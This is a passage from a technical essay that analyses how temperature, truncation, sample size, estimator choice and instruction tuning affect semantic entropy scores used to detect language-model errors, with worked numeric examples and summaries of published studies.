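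Questions A and B reversed their order between T = 1 and T = 0.5. The reason is clearest if A has two answers with a probability of exactly 0.5 each. Changing the temperature raises both probabilities to the same power, so they stay equal and A scores 0.69 nats at every temperature. B, with one answer at 0.8 and ten at 0.02 each, still drops from 0.96 nats at T = 1 to 0.05 at T = 0.5.

The order of the two questions' scores reverses at about T = 0.88, which isn't an extreme setting. At T = 1, B's score is rising at 2.18 nats per unit of temperature, ten times the rate for the question about France.

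Real questions could easily differ in this way. A model that splits its answers evenly between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D resembles A, while one that usually gives the right name but occasionally gives one of many wrong ones resembles B. Low temperatures remove the rare wrong names and leave the even split unchanged. High temperatures make the wrong names more likely, raising B's score to 2.08 at T = 2.

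### Temperature acts on wordings

Temperature changes the probabilities of strings, and the probabilities of meaning clusters change only as a result. Suppose a model answers a question with "Canada" with probability 0.4, or with "USA", "US" or "America" with probability 0.2 each. At T = 1, the United States cluster is more likely, with a total of 0.6. Lowering T to 0.5 squares each string's probability, giving 0.16 for "Canada" and 0.04 for each of the other three. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, Canada leads with 57%.

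The entropy over the two meanings also changes unexpectedly, rising from 0.67 to 0.68 nats as T falls from 1 to 0.5, and it is only 0.63 at T = 2. The formula for the slope still holds for the entropy over the four strings, but not for the entropy over meanings when some strings share a meaning. If the temperature acted directly on the two meanings, America would still be the more probable one at T = 0.5, with 69%, and the entropy would fall to 0.62.

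Temperature also affects grading. In the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, the graded answer is sampled at T = 0.1, where this model would output "Canada" more than 99% of the time. The entropy score is based on answers sampled at T = 1, most of which would name the United States. The answer graded as the model's best attempt can therefore be the less common one at T = 1, selected only because the other answer's probability is split among several names.

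### Answers of more than one token

With longer answers, the software applies the temperature at each step and rescales the probabilities of the next token before it continues:

$$q(s \mid x) = \prod_i \frac{p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v \mid s_{<i}, x)^{1/T}}$$

Tempering whole answers would mean raising $P(s \mid x)$ to the power $1/T$ and dividing by a single total over all possible answers. Token-by-token sampling has the same numerator but rescales at every step, so it divides each answer by the totals along that answer's own path. Below T = 1, those totals are small at steps where many tokens are plausible, so token-by-token sampling favours answers that pass through such steps, relative to whole-answer tempering.

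Suppose a model is naming an author. It starts with "John" 60% of the time and then continues with "Smith" or "Brown" equally often. The other 40% of the time it starts with "Mary" and always continues with "Jones". Mary Jones is therefore the most likely answer at 40%, ahead of John Smith and John Brown at 30% each. Tempering whole answers at T = 0.5 raises Mary Jones to 47%. Tempering token by token lowers her to 31%, because the first step boosts "John" over "Mary" even though the probability of "John" is later split between two answers.

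As T approaches zero, whole-answer tempering always gives Mary Jones, so the entropy is zero. The token-by-token sampler always starts with "John" and then splits evenly between two answers, so the entropy is 0.69. Researchers use the token-by-token version because a model gives only the next token's probabilities, and nobody can sum over every possible answer. The formula for one-token answers is therefore only a guide for sentences.

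### What top-p and top-k cut off

Truncation also works on tokens. With top-p at 0.9, Paris and Rome together reach the limit in the example about France, so London never appears and the entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.69 nats. On question B, the sampler keeps the main answer and only five of its ten rivals, which lowers the entropy from 0.96 to 0.53. Question A keeps both answers, so its score stays at 0.69. The top-p value in the 2024 study is therefore enough to reverse the order of A and B at T = 1.

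Top-k at 50, the other limit in that study, would not change any of these examples. It probably removes little at most steps when T = 1. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) examined 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. At the median step, the tokens outside the ten most likely had a combined probability of less than 0.0001. But the median mostly reflects easy steps, and the steps that matter for semantic entropy are those where several names or numbers are plausible.

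Top-k matters much more at high temperatures. Suppose one token has almost all the probability at some step, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.0001 equally, so each has a probability of one in a billion. Sampling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability before renormalizing. Each unlikely token then has a weight of about 0.00003, and together they outweigh the likely one by about three to one, so the sampler would usually pick nonsense. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens reduces that risk to about 0.2%. A score at T = 2 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the truncation.

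Truncation removes an answer if it contains a token that is unlikely at its own step, so it doesn't always remove the least likely answers. A ten-token answer survives if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.6, although the whole answer has a probability of only 0.006. But a one-token answer with a probability of 0.08 is removed if another token has the remaining 0.92.

Few experiments have tested how much truncation affects semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues left top-p and top-k to future research in 2023, and *Monte Carlo Temperature*, a 2025 study of temperature, did the same.

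### When the log-probabilities belong to another temperature

Moslonka and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and the OpenAI interface typically return log-probabilities at T = 1, whatever the sampling temperature. An estimator that weights answers by probability may therefore combine answers sampled at T = 0.5 with weights from the T = 1 distribution.

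The result depends on how the estimator treats repeated answers. Suppose we draw a very large number of answers to the question about France at T = 0.5. The discrete estimator gives 0.77 nats. The normalised estimator can give any of four values:

| How a repeated answer counts | Log-probabilities at T = 1 | Log-probabilities at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, however often it appears | 0.94 | 0.77 |
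| Every time it appears | 0.67 | 0.61 |

If each distinct answer counts once, the weights are the probabilities at T = 1, and the sampling temperature affects only which answers turn up. If every repetition counts, likely answers are double-counted, because they appear more often and each appearance has more weight. An answer's total weight is then proportional to $p^3$ ($p^2$ from the sampling times $p$ from the reported probability), as it would be at a temperature of one third. Double counting also occurs when the samples and log-probabilities are both at T = 1, where counting every repetition gives a score of 0.77 instead of 0.94.

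A researcher who knows each answer's probability at both temperatures can correct for the difference by weighting each sampled answer by its probability at T = 1 divided by its probability at the sampling temperature. London would get a weight of 4.2 and Paris 0.84, which on average restores their shares at T = 1. The correction becomes unreliable at low temperatures, where a few rare answers get very large weights, and it can't recover answers that truncation has removed.

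Moslonka and colleagues see an advantage in log-probabilities at T = 1. Their score averages next-token entropy over a single answer, and they say it measures the model's "intrinsic hesitation" even if the user samples at a low temperature. This is true at any one step, since the T = 1 probabilities depend only on the model and the text so far. But the sampling temperature affects that text, as they acknowledge, so the average over an answer can still change.

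### What happens to AUROC

Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy detected errors best at T = 0.5 on TriviaQA, as measured by AUROC. They explain this as a trade-off, because higher temperatures give more varied answers, which should cover more of the possible meanings, but also more wrong answers. They found the same optimum on CoQA and suggested that it might generalise.

They also tried multinomial beam search, a sampling method that concentrates on likely answers. It reduced the variety of the answers, measured by how little their wording overlaps, from 0.490 to 0.258, and AUROC fell from 0.758 to 0.735.

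At high temperatures on CoQA, semantic entropy did worse than length-normalised entropy, which doesn't use clustering. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 of the clustering judge's decisions by hand at T = 1.5. Many answers were senseless combinations of words from the passage, and the judge was right only 61% of the time, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. So changing the temperature can also change the judge's accuracy. This fits fairly well with the view that semantic entropy is a property of the model, because a drop in AUROC at high temperatures may partly be measurement error.

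T = 0.5 has not generalised as hoped. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on four datasets in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, with five answers per question and temperatures from 0.1 to 1. For semantic entropy with Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on TriviaQA but 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on TriviaQA was 1.0, the highest they tried.

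They then measured how much AUROC drops when the best temperature isn't known in advance. They tried the fixed temperature that did best on average on other models and datasets, a fixed temperature chosen at random, and their own proposal, which samples the five answers to each question at different temperatures (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1). The shortfalls below are percentages of the AUROC at the best temperature. The averages for semantic entropy come from their detailed results for three of the models, because the fourth returned no probabilities.

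| Temperature | Mean shortfall, all five uncertainty scores | Mean shortfall, semantic entropy | Mean AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each model and dataset | 0 | 0 | 0.764 |
| Mixed | 3.77% | 3.0% | 0.740 |
| Best on average elsewhere | 5.34% | 5.1% | 0.724 |
| Random | 5.85% | 6.8% | 0.711 |

These losses look small, partly because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A random temperature loses about a fifth of the gain over chance that semantic entropy can achieve, and the best fixed temperature loses about 15%. The worst case was Falcon-40B on SVAMP, where the fixed temperature that did best elsewhere gave an AUROC of 0.654 instead of 0.768.

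However, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the losses. Cecere and colleagues picked the best temperature on the same questions they used for testing, so some of that temperature's lead is due to chance. With 1,000 questions, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, and the highest of several such estimates tends to be too high.

Mixing temperatures is sensible for someone who can't tune the setting, but the score still depends on the range of temperatures used. For a one-token answer, mixing makes the discrete estimator approximate the entropy of the average of the five tempered distributions. On question B, that entropy is 0.36 nats, about what a fixed temperature of 0.73 would give.

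### Fitting a temperature to the answers

Another approach is to learn the temperature from data. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) did this for three instruction-tuned models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they used about 60,000 questions with reference answers to find a temperature that made the model's token probabilities match those answers better. They tried several versions of the training objective, used 2,000 separate questions to choose among the results, and tested on 2,000 more, sampling ten answers to each.

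Their main aim was calibration. They took a cluster's share of the weight as the model's confidence in that meaning and compared the confidence in the top cluster with how often it was right. Their calibration error sorts the questions by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The results for Qwen 2.5, using the discrete estimator, were:

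| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Calibration error at the two fixed temperatures | 0.308 and 0.165 | 0.487 and 0.319 | 0.051 and 0.050 |
| Calibration error at the fitted temperature | 0.080 | 0.155 | 0.058 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy at the two fixed temperatures | 0.755 and 0.833 | 0.690 and 0.749 | 0.590 and 0.653 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy at the fitted temperature | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.707 |

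The paper lists results at fixed temperatures of 1 and 0.5, in that order, but the labels look swapped. For Mistral's model on TriviaQA, the fitting procedure returned a temperature of exactly 1.00 for five of the seven confidence measures, so these results should match the ones at T = 1. Instead, four of the five calibration errors match the row labeled T = 0.5 to within 0.001. If the labels are swapped, Qwen's AUROC improves from T = 0.5 to T = 1 and again at the fitted temperature. If they are right, it is lowest at T = 1 and higher on both sides, which would be odd. The fitted temperature is best in either case, but the results can't be used to confirm that 0.5 is better than 1.

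All the fitted temperatures in the study lie between 1.00 and 2.41, well above the 0.5 that suited the OPT models and mostly outside the range that Cecere and colleagues tested. Instruction tuning may partly explain this. Fitting the temperature doesn't always help. On SQuAD, where Qwen answers about 94% of the questions correctly, it made calibration slightly worse, though AUROC rose. With the normalised estimator on Natural Questions, AUROC was 0.737 at the fitted temperature and 0.745 at the better fixed temperature.

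Lamb and colleagues also tried methods with many more parameters, including one that learns a separate temperature for each token position. These generally did worse. They argue that this is because a flexible method can reduce its training error by adjusting words that add nothing to the meaning, while a single temperature has to suit the whole answer.

### What the experiments say about the three views

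The moderate losses in AUROC are what we should expect if semantic entropy is a property of the model and temperature mainly adds error to its measurement. At low temperatures, five or ten answers nearly always agree, so many questions get the same score. At high temperatures, the answers degenerate and are harder for the judge to cluster. The error is smallest at some temperature in between, which need not be the same for every model. Rescaling a network's logits doesn't change what it can do, so different models may need different temperatures to put their logits on the same scale.

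It is harder to explain why one model needs different temperatures for different datasets. A defender can say that the balance between variety and nonsense depends on the kind of answer, and that the best temperature is hard to pin down when the AUROC curve is flat. I find this plausible for small differences in AUROC but less plausible for the gap on SVAMP.

The reversal between questions A and B is a bigger problem, because measurement error can't explain it. It is consistent with the settings-relative view, since the score measures different things at the two temperatures. At a low temperature it shows whether another answer is close in probability to the most likely one, while at a high temperature it also counts the unlikely alternatives.

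Nobody yet knows how common such reversals are on real questions. All three experiments report AUROC and similar summaries, but none compares rankings at different temperatures.

### Does a fitted temperature recover the model's uncertainty?

There is a good argument that semantic entropy computed at a fitted temperature still reflects the model. The temperature is a single number, so it can't store which of thousands of questions the model gets wrong. If changing it raises AUROC on new questions, the information that separates right answers from wrong ones must already have been in the model's probabilities. On this account, training left the logits on the wrong scale, and fitting the temperature corrects it.

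But a correction of scale should be the same whatever one measures, and the fitted temperatures vary. For Llama 3.1 with the discrete estimator, the fitted temperature is 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions. For Qwen on TriviaQA alone, it ranges from 1.32 to 2.07 depending on the formula that turns clusters into confidences. Some of this spread may come from choosing among a handful of candidate temperatures with similar results. Still, if the model has a definite amount of uncertainty about a question, that amount shouldn't depend on which dataset the question belongs to or which formula is applied to the clusters.

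Fitting the temperature to reference answers also gives reason to doubt that the score measures the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a weather forecaster says she is 90% sure of rain on days when it rains 60% of the time. Replacing her 90% with 60% gives a better forecast, but she was still 90% sure. In the same way, the fitting brings the score closer to how often the model is right, which depends on the world as well as the model. Lamb and colleagues defend refitting for each dataset because it "adjusts the model's beliefs to align with the uncertainty of the new domain". If that is right, the fitted score measures the adjusted beliefs, and calibration can't reveal the model's uncertainty before the adjustment.

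## How the number of samples changes the score

Each temperature gives the answers a different distribution, with its own exact entropy, and taking more samples doesn't change that distribution. With the model, prompt, sampler and judge fixed, the discrete score approaches a single value as the number of answers, $n$, grows. Ciosek and colleagues estimate this value, adding samples until the estimate is good enough.

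A score computed from a finite sample differs from the limit partly by chance. For the question about France, where Paris, Rome and London have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, scores from ten answers vary around their average by roughly 0.15 nats. That average is also below the limit, and averaging over more questions doesn't correct this bias.

### The ceiling

With $n$ answers, the discrete estimator's score can't exceed $\log n$, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning and so a share of $1/n$. The maximum is 1.61 nats for five answers and 2.30 for ten. If a model spreads its answers evenly over twenty meanings, its entropy is 3.00 nats, so any score from ten answers will be too low.

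The ceiling matters when setting a threshold. In the biography test, Farquhar and colleagues scored only four answers per question, so no score could exceed 1.39 nats, apart from those set by their rule for refusals. A system that refuses to answer when the score is above 1.5 nats could refuse if it sampled ten answers, but never if it sampled four.

Small samples are also uninformative when the score is zero. Ten answers with the same meaning score zero, but a model that gives other meanings a total probability of 26% would still produce ten such answers 5% of the time.

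### Why the average score is too low

The discrete estimator replaces each meaning's probability $p_i$ with its share of the sample, $\hat p_i$. These shares are right on average. The entropy computed from them isn't, because the curve $-p \log p$ bends downwards, so a share that is too high in one sample and too low in the next gives a lower average than the true share would. Expanding the curve to second order around $p_i$ gives the size of the loss:

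$$\mathbb{E}[-\hat p_i \log \hat p_i] \approx -p_i \log p_i - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i)}{2p_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_i) = \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}$$

Each meaning therefore loses $(1-p_i)/(2n)$. Summed over $K$ meanings, the expected shortfall is

$$H - \mathbb{E}[\hat H] \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

For three meanings and ten answers, the approximation gives 0.1 nats, which is close to the exact figure of 0.11 for the question about France.

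The formula is less accurate when many meanings are rare. Question B has one meaning with a probability of 0.8 and ten with a probability of 0.02 each. With ten sampled answers, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.50, but the exact value is 0.36. For 100 equally likely meanings, it gives 4.95, which is more than the entropy (4.61) and would make the average score negative. The expansion assumes that each meaning's share of the sample is close to its true probability, but in a sample of ten, a meaning with a probability of 0.02 has a share of either zero or at least 0.1.

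Dudok de Wit, in *When do finite sample effects significantly affect entropy estimates?*, explains that corrections of this kind hold only if each observed item has turned up many times, and that rare items missing from the sample add a bias of their own. One of his examples is a string of 2,000 symbols from a process like tossing a biased coin. The entropy per symbol should be the same for short and long blocks, but the estimate falls for long blocks because 2,000 symbols can't include all the possible ones. Someone who didn't know the true entropy could easily mistake this sampling effect for evidence that the process had a short memory.

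The error provably vanishes as the number of answers grows, but the existing guarantees are of little use for a sample of ten answers. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves a bound on the error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and depends on the number of meanings and the probability of the rarest one. One term in the bound makes sense only when the sample is large enough, and the question about France needs at least about 120 answers.

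### How the shortfall can reverse an order

The table gives the average discrete score for three invented questions, calculated exactly from the probabilities of their answers. Question A has two answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Answers sampled | France | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
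| Limit | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

B has the highest entropy of the three, but the lowest average score with five or ten answers. In 11% of ten-answer samples, B's main answer comes up every time and the score is exactly zero, compared with fewer than 1% for A. Averaging over repeated ten-answer samples would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

A small sample often misses rare answers, and a low temperature has a similar effect, so the two settings interact. When the temperature rises from 1 to 2, B's exact entropy rises from 0.96 to 2.08, while the average score from ten answers rises from 0.60 to 1.53. An experiment that used ten answers per question to compare temperatures would therefore understate the effect of temperature on questions like B.

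### The 2023 estimator

The bias of the discrete estimator is at least well understood. The estimator in the 2023 paper has a different problem. Kuhn and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities of the distinct clusters they found:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Semantic entropy is the average of $-\log P$ over draws from the model, so a meaning with a probability of 0.5 should count five times as much as one with a probability of 0.1. The 2023 formula is described as an unbiased estimator of semantic entropy, but it averages $-\log P$ with every cluster counted once.

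Suppose ten answers to the question about France include five for Paris, four for Rome and one for London, and we know the three probabilities exactly. Their negative logs are 0.69, 0.92 and 2.30. Averaging these over the ten draws gives the correct entropy, 0.94. Averaging over the three clusters gives 1.30, which is more than the largest entropy three meanings can have (1.10). Once all three meanings have appeared, the cluster average stays at 1.30 however many more samples we draw. For question B it ends up at 3.58, when the true value is 0.96.

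This holds beyond these examples. Once the sample includes every meaning, the average over clusters is at least $\log K$, and it equals the entropy only if all the meanings are equally likely. Before that point, the score can jump when one rare answer appears. For example, the formula gives 0.80 when the sample contains only Paris and Rome, and a single London answer raises it by half a nat.

The estimator that Farquhar and colleagues adopted in 2024 weights each cluster's log-probability by that cluster's share of the total probability. When all three meanings are in the sample, it gives 0.94. If London is missing, which happens in 35% of ten-answer samples, it rescales Paris and Rome to 0.56 and 0.44 and gives 0.69. If it counts each distinct answer once, it averages 0.85 for ten answers. This is hardly better than the discrete estimator's 0.83, because knowing the exact probabilities of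 the sampled answers doesn't help much when the loss comes from answers missing from the sample.

Rescaling also discards useful information. If all ten answers to question B are the main one, the 2023 formula gives 0.22, the negative log of 0.8, so the score still reflects the 20% that the sample missed. The 2024 formula divides 0.8 by itself and gives zero. The newer formula estimates entropy better, but the older one still predicted errors well on TriviaQA, so a score can predict errors without estimating the entropy that its formula was meant to estimate.

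### How large the shortfall is in practice

The true entropy of a real model is unknown, so the shortfall has to be measured against a stand-in. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* uses the probability-weighted score from 100 answers per question. The study covers five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025 and sampled at T = 1. It justifies stopping at 100 by showing that, well before that point, each additional ten answers add little to the estimated distribution. The stand-in has the same downward bias as the scores it is used to check, so the real shortfalls are probably somewhat larger.

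The usual discrete estimator underestimated semantic entropy on average at ordinary sample sizes. The table shows the root mean squared error with ten answers, which includes random scatter as well as bias. The units are nats if the study used natural logarithms, which it doesn't specify. POTATO is a set of 131 questions that the researchers made for the study. Each question, such as "Name a continent on Earth", has several right answers.

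| Dataset | Discrete estimator, range over five models | Corrected estimator |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.30–0.82 | 0.24–0.67 |
| SQuAD | 0.42–1.20 | 0.35–0.87 |
| POTATO | 0.59–1.38 | 0.49–0.85 |
| BioASQ | 1.28–1.43 | 0.83–0.91 |

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the error is more than half of the scale's 2.30-nat range. The error also varies by model. On HotpotQA, it is 0.30 for Gemma 3 and 0.82 for Llama 3.1, so a difference between their average scores at ten answers would partly reflect the difference in their biases.

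Access to token probabilities made little difference. The probability-weighted score fell short by about as much as the discrete one, and the two methods gave the clusters almost identical shares.

### Correcting for unseen meanings

The correction comes from ecology, where researchers have to estimate how many species they failed to catch. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once in $n$ answers, then $f_1/n$ estimates the probability that the next answer will have a new meaning. When ten answers split into three meanings with seven, two and one answers, that probability is estimated at 10%. The ecologists' estimator therefore shrinks each meaning's share by 10%, to 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each meaning's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a meaning with that reduced share would appear in a sample of ten. This raises the score from 0.80 to 1.00.

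The method breaks down if all ten answers differ in meaning, since the estimated probability of a new meaning is then 100%. The 2025 study therefore also estimates the number of meanings from the judge's entailment probabilities for every pair of answers, and uses the larger of the two estimates. Its corrected estimator had the lowest error for every model and dataset tested. However, the correction gives the judge a second way to influence the score.

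The corrected score can also be too high. On three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers, one of them very rare, and both happened to appear among the first ten. After 100 answers, the corrected score was still about ten times too high.

Better corrections can reduce the bias, but none removes it for every distribution, because the average of any estimate from $n$ draws is a polynomial in the probabilities and entropy is not. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared eight estimators on simulated samples of ten from 72 distributions. For equally likely labels, the usual estimator had an average error of 0.33 with two to ten labels and 1.39 with twenty to fifty. Their estimator reduced these errors to 0.25 and 0.49, but it also gives zero when every item in the sample has the same label. They found that when labels outnumbered samples, the estimators with the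 least bias generally had the most scatter.

### Counting meanings instead

A simpler score is the number of distinct meanings among the sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that their largest model averaged 3.89 meanings in ten answers to TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA the gap was wider, 0.66 against 0.77.

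The 2025 study ranked eleven scores by how well they detected errors across five models and three datasets. The simple count and both usual versions of semantic entropy were in the bottom group, with 95% intervals for their ranks of 7th to 11th. Two estimates of the total number of meanings, including unseen ones, did much better. The one based on entailment probabilities ranked between 1st and 3rd, and the study's combined estimate ranked between 1st and 4th. A third estimate, which uses only how many meanings appeared and how many appeared once, stayed in the bottom group. Corrected entropy ranked 4th or 5th.

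There is only weak evidence that scores detect errors better when they estimate the entropy more accurately. The ecologists' correction reduced the estimation error in almost every case, yet it stayed in the bottom group. The scores that moved up all used the entailment probabilities, which measure how close two answers are in meaning, not just whether they match. That extra information may explain most of the gain. Similarly, McCabe and Huang tested five corrected estimators on models of up to 32 billion parameters and found average AUROCs within 0.0006 of each other, even though the estimators' errors differed widely in simulations. All five slightly beat the usual versions of semantic entropy.

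So the bias may matter little for detecting errors, at least on questions like these. This also means we can't use AUROC to judge whether ten answers are enough to measure the entropy.

### When the meanings keep coming

The number of samples matters less for short factual questions, where a model usually has only a few plausible answers, than for programs, which can go wrong in many more ways. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, sampled programs from GPT-4o at T = 1 for 175 competition problems and clustered together programs that behaved the same. Mean semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty. They write the formula with "log" without stating the base, so these figures could be in nats or bits. Both are below the ceiling in either unit, and the 83% increase doesn't depend on the base.

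If the figures are in nats, the $(K-1)/(2n)$ formula gives such a rise only with about 13 kinds of program behaviour. The formula doesn't apply here, because it requires each behaviour to appear several times, which is impossible with 13 behaviours and five samples. Still, the result suggests that the typical problem had far more behaviours than five samples could reveal.

Dai and colleagues settled on thirty samples because growth was much slower after that. This is a reasonable compromise to limit computation, but slow growth can still add up. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a similar test in which a model wrote formal specifications for 161 programming tasks. Mean entropy, which the paper states in bits, was 1.44 with five attempts, 2.84 with thirty and 3.17 with fifty. The researchers took each smaller sample from the start of the same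 sequence of fifty, so the rise doesn't come from drawing a new batch. If the remaining gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ from thirty attempts on, the limit would be about 3.7 bits, and a long tail of rare specifications would push it higher.

### What this means for the model-property view

Semantic entropy scores can vary with the number of samples and still estimate an uncertainty the model has. The model-property view treats the settings as sources of measurement error, and this is right for the number of samples. The score approaches a limit as the number of samples grows, and we know the direction and rough size of the discrete estimator's error. But more samples won't correct the clustering judge's mistakes or show which temperature's limit is the model's uncertainty.

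Scores from five and ten answers aren't comparable, even for the same model and question. Dividing by $\log n$ puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't fix this. The average for the question about France becomes 0.45 with five answers, 0.36 with ten and 0.20 with a hundred. It continues to fall towards zero because the entropy levels off while $\log n$ keeps growing, so the limit of the divided score can't usefully describe the model.

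Using the same number of answers for every question makes the scores comparable in one sense, but the shortfall is still larger for questions with more meanings. To find out which of two questions the model is more uncertain about, we need enough answers that adding more would not change the order, and ten are too few for A and B. Testing whether temperature changes the order of real questions also requires enough answers. With ten per question, two temperatures could appear to agree because neither sample was large enough to include the rare answers.

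## What instruction tuning does to the score

Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, whereas changing the temperature, the number of samples or the judge does not. If a tuned model scores lower than its base model, which has only been pretrained, it may therefore really be less uncertain.

Instruction tuning could narrow the range of a model's answers without much changing what it can recall. Suppose a base model names KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib 60% of the time and KRAS G12D the other 40%, and after tuning it names G12C 97% of the time. Its semantic entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.13 nats. The model may have learned the fact during tuning. Or tuning may only have made it settle on one answer, in which case it would have become just as consistent if its more likely answer had been wrong.

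### Why preference training resembles a lower temperature

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred ones more probable. A common form gives each answer a reward $r$ and applies a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its optimum, the tuned model gives an answer the probability

$$Q(s \mid x) = \frac{P(s \mid x)\,e^{r(x,s)/\beta}}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,s')/\beta}}$$

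where $P$ is the starting model's probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

The rewards may favour answers that were already likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer answers that base models find more probable, even between equally correct answers. Suppose this habit adds $\alpha \log P(s \mid x)$ to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The formula then reduces to

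$$Q(s \mid x) \propto P(s \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Tempering whole answers at $T = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ would give this same distribution. When $\alpha = \beta$, T = 0.5, and the score for the question about France drops from 0.94 to 0.77 nats. For one-token answers, sampling the tuned model at T = 2 would then restore the original probabilities exactly.

If tuning did only this, it would have the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, so the change in the weights would hardly matter.

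But the rest of the reward varies from answer to answer and from question to question. Suppose the base model splits evenly between two answers on each of two questions, so that both questions score 0.69 nats at any temperature. If the reward makes one answer to the first question nine times as probable as the other, but is the same for both answers to the second, the first question's score drops to 0.33 and the second's stays at 0.69. Tuning has given the two questions different scores, which no change in temperature could do, and the difference may come from what the annotators liked.

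Tuning can also affect some parts of an answer more than others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes how tuning concentrates probability on fewer continuations, mainly early in a response, where base models still have many plausible ones. In reinforcement learning, the narrowing also depends on which tokens are used for training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell most when training used only tokens from attempts that did at least as well as expected, and stayed high when it used only tokens from attempts that did no better than expected.

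### Calibration over meanings

The earliest well-known evidence on how tuning affects confidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the tuned model's matched less well. Each answer was a single token, the letter of the chosen option, so the results couldn't show whether tuning has the same effect on confidence in meanings.

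Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this in over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They held the temperature at 1 and sampled 50 answers to each question in two mathematics and two factual datasets. A tuned Qwen3 model extracted short answers from the factual responses and from mathematics responses written as sentences. It also grouped the factual answers by meaning. Like Lamb and colleagues, they took the largest cluster's share of the answers as the tested model's confidence and compared it with how often that cluster was right.

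Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. To isolate the effect of the training method, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned only on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

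Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the pretraining loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose a model puts 70% on its most probable meaning for a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Lowering that share to 60%, without changing the relative probabilities of the meaning's wordings, would reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They conjecture that pretraining makes these improvements when they are easy to learn, which requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. DPO and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them, although it doesn't rule it out.

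The same reasoning predicts poor calibration when models reason step by step before answering, since they can't easily predict their final answer in advance. Base models that reasoned this way on GSM8K were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was worse where the add-ons predicted poorly, which was mostly in the step-by-step setting.

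These results strengthen the case for T = 1 as a reference point for base models that answer directly, because those models' cluster shares at that temperature match how often they are right. The results don't fully carry over to semantic entropy, which also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. We also can't tell from overconfidence after tuning whether the model's own confidence rose or only its consistency.

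### How much variety tuning removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, using the weights its developers publish after each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a fixed T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. This measure isn't semantic entropy, but it should usually move in the same direction.

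The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the Think version, which reasons before it answers, and 0.11 in the Instruct version, which answers directly. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
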